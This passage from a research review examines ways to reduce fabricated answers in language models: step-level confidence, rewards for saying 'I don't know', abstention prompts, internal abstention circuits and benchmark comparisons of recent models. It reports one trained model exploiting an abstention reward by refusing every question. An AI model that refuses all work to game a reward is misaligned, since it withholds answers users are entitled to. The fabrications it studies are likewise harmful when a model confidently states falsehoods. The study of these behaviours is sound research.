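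A single confidence score for a whole answer is of limited use in longer text, where one invented date may sit among true statements. Wu and colleagues had the model give a separate confidence for each step of a solution, although the training checked only the final answer. If the step confidences are multiplied, ten steps at 80% give a total of 11%, which may be about right for a wrong solution even though every step looks trustworthy. If the lowest confidence is used as the total instead, the model has to mark down at least one step to give a wrong solution a low score. This change raised the AUROC for separating right steps from wrong ones, as judged by GPT-5, from 0.62 to 0.79. The same approach might flag invented details in a biography, but the test covered only mathematics.

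### Rewarding "I don't know"

A model can also learn to abstain by itself. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues added an "I don't know" token to a model's vocabulary and continued its pretraining. Where the model's top prediction was wrong, the training moved part of the target probability to the new token. More recent work uses rewards. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, gave 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable number of points, $r$, for abstaining. Answering then pays off when

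$$p - (1-p) > r, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{1+r}{2}$$

They trained two small models on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams. The table gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions:

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Qwen-3-4B (right / wrong / abstained) | Granite-3.3-2B (right / wrong / abstained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no option to abstain | – | 67.5 / 32.5 / 0 | 46.8 / 53.2 / 0 |
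| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

With the highest reward, Qwen gave 68% fewer wrong answers and 29% fewer right ones than the untrained model. That is close to the trade-off in Yona and colleagues' simulation, where removing 65% of the errors also removed about 35% of the right answers. The test set had only about 100 questions, so each percentage could be off by up to ten points, but the fall in errors is too large to be due to chance.

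Granite shows how this training can go wrong. With a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, it abstained on every question. That scored better than answering everything, which would have averaged −0.06 points per question, but training never got it to do better still by answering only the questions it was likely to get right. So a reward for abstaining can eliminate fabrication without improving self-assessment.

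On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite had the opposite problem. Before training it abstained on only 0.03% of them, so the program had almost no abstentions to reward and the model never learned to abstain. Its wrong answers still fell from 54% to 34%, because training made it better at mathematics. To get the model to abstain, Jha and colleagues first trained another copy on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the right answers. After reinforcement learning, that copy gave 35% right answers, 26% wrong ones and 39% abstentions. Per 100 problems, it gave 8 fewer wrong answers than the copy that never abstained, but also 31 fewer right ones. The two copies had somewhat different rewards for abstaining, but for this model, learning more mathematics was clearly the better way to reduce errors, because it did so without losing right answers.

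### Changing only the prompt

Some models can abstain usefully without new training. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote a prompt containing a request for the model's confidence, the points for each outcome and principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. In the main test, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0.4, so answering had the higher expected score only when the chance of being right was above 70%. After each abstention, they asked the model for its best guess to count the right answers it had withheld.

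Here are the results for GPT-5 mini per 100 questions from PopQA, which asks about many obscure people and works:

| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 45 | 52 | 3 |
| Permission to say "I don't know" when uncertain | 23 | 6 | 71 |
| I-CALM prompt | 36 | 20 | 44 |
| Cut-off on stated confidence | 38 | 18 | 44 |

The I-CALM prompt removed 61% of the errors and 20% of the right answers. Simple permission to abstain removed 88% of the errors but also half of the right answers. If an error loses 1 point and abstaining earns nothing, both prompts score about 16 points per 100 questions. Simple permission also has unpredictable effects. With the same instruction, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite answered 70% of the questions and Llama-3-8B answered only 0.2%.

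For GPT-5 mini, the last row shows that a program could do slightly better than I-CALM by asking the model how confident it is in each answer and withholding the answers with the lowest confidence. For the other two models, I-CALM did better than this method. Zong and colleagues also removed parts of the prompt one at a time and found that announcing points for abstaining had the strongest effect.

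These results support OpenAI's argument about incentives, since changing the announced points was enough to prevent many false answers. But 36% of the answers that GPT-5 mini still gave under I-CALM were wrong, and better incentives can't remove errors that the model makes with high confidence.

All these methods train or elicit first-order confidence, or train abstention. None of the experiments includes a model trained to output the weight of its evidence, so they don't show whether such a model would do better. To test this directly, researchers could train copies of the same model, one with each kind of training, and count how many right answers each copy loses when wrong answers are reduced to the same number.

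### Signals that models fail to use

A measure of evidence would help little if it didn't affect the model's answers, and models already seem not to use some of what they compute. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied questions with no definite answer and questions whose supporting text was missing. They measured the difference, just before the model began its reply, between the highest logit among tokens that start an abstention, such as "Unsure", and the highest logit among all other tokens. In ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, this difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but the models leaned towards answering nearly 30% of the unanswerable ones.

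To find out which parts of the network cause this, Nguyen and colleagues put an adjustable gate on every attention head and feed-forward block. They trained the gates to promote answering on answerable questions and abstaining on unanswerable ones, while a second term in the loss pushed all the gates open or all of them closed. The components whose gates resisted this push, typically about 5% of the network's components, make up what they call the commit-abstain circuit. Components that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision.

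Moderately amplifying the abstaining components reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it raised abstentions on answerable ones from 32.0% to 41.5%, mostly trading one kind of mistake for the other. A small network that uses the circuit's activity as input did better, cutting wrongful abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7% and raising the share of correct decisions from 69% to 81%. If half of the questions were answerable, which fits the reported figures, the network reduced answers to unanswerable questions only from about 30% to 25%. The circuit was much more useful for recovering good answers than for preventing fabrication. Nguyen and colleagues did not study false answers to answerable questions, such as when someone's birthday is.

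In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) looked at answerable questions and asked whether the right answer was available when a model gave a wrong one. They added up the probabilities of all first tokens that could begin an accepted form of the right answer. In one example, the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. "Saint" had a probability of 0.244, "St" 0.115 and "C" 0.131, for a total of 0.49. But the program picked "Mos" because it was the most likely single token, at 0.312.

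Yeom and colleagues call a wrong answer a commitment failure if the model gave the right answer a total probability of at least 0.2. In nine instruction-tuned models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, 16% to 47% of wrong answers were commitment failures, and the share rose with model size. These figures don't show that models often know the answer and say something else. In about 80% of these cases, the model picked a first token that fitted the right answer and then went wrong, for example by writing "Adam Levine" where the answer was "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" is poor evidence that the model knew the answer was Smith. The other cases, in which the model picked a first token that fitted no form of the right answer, made up only 2.9% to 10.2% of all wrong answers.

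When the probability is spread over several spellings, as in the cathedral example, sampling many answers and giving the one with the most common meaning should help. In the larger instruction-tuned models, though, the usual problem was that a wrong answer had a higher probability than the right one. The average probability of the wrong token in these cases rose from 0.31 in the smallest instruction-tuned Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest, but stayed near 0.30 at every size in models with only pretraining. Instruction tuning seems to make large models put more probability on their answers, whether right or wrong.

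Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for right answers inside eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They checked whether a probe on the middle layers scored the first token of the right answer above those of other answers of the same kind, such as other cities. It did so in 27% to 31% of the failures, compared with 10% to 15% for a probe trained on random labels. They then raised the right token's score in the final layer to a level typical of the model's successes. The model now began with the right token in 83% to 92% of the failures, but it completed the right answer in only 30.5% to 38.0%. (These figures are from the corrected version of the paper. An error had distorted the final-layer measurements in the original, and Ruscio and Thompson withdrew its division of models into two types.)

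The edit can't serve as a remedy because it requires knowing the right answer. Even when given the beginning of the answer, the models usually could not finish it. This suggests that many of these failures involve missing knowledge, not just a failure to select an answer the model already knew.

Other failures depended on wording. Ruscio and Thompson found 18 to 45 cases per model in which one prompt format produced the right answer and another did not. Copying the model's internal vector from the successful prompt into the failing one, about three quarters of the way through the network, recovered the right first token in 56% to 89% of the cases. Copying a vector from a different question recovered at most 12%. So models sometimes fabricate an answer even when they can retrieve the fact. A count of training evidence would not flag these cases, because the evidence is the same for both wordings.

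### Recent models

Differences between commercial models also suggest that self-assessment and restraint are separate abilities. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) gave 14 models 3,000 questions about invented things, events after the models' training, very obscure facts and details missing from a supplied document. Each model's score combined how often it abstained or hedged, how often it avoided stating a falsehood outright, and how well its confidence matched its accuracy when it answered. Scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.81, although nearly all the models could find information that was in a document. Models that held back more often were not reliably better calibrated, but 14 models are too few to rule out a connection. The test also favours caution, since a model that always abstained would get full marks on the first two measures.

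Developers' figures are hard to compare. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gave the model's highest score on each test across all levels of reasoning effort. Two Stanford researchers told the magazine that the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a release, does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran the tests. These details matter for hallucination because an error rate means little without the share of questions the model declined to answer.

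*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, reports that Claude Mythos Preview answered 60.1% of a set of difficult questions correctly without web search and was unsure about 12.9%. It got the remaining 27% wrong, for a net score (right minus wrong) of 33. The older Opus 4.6 got 41% right. Anthropic also says hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 is "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6.

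Newer models do not always abstain more. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions answered without search. It gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. Because the models differ in many ways besides how they handle uncertainty, such comparisons can't show which kind of training reduces fabrication.
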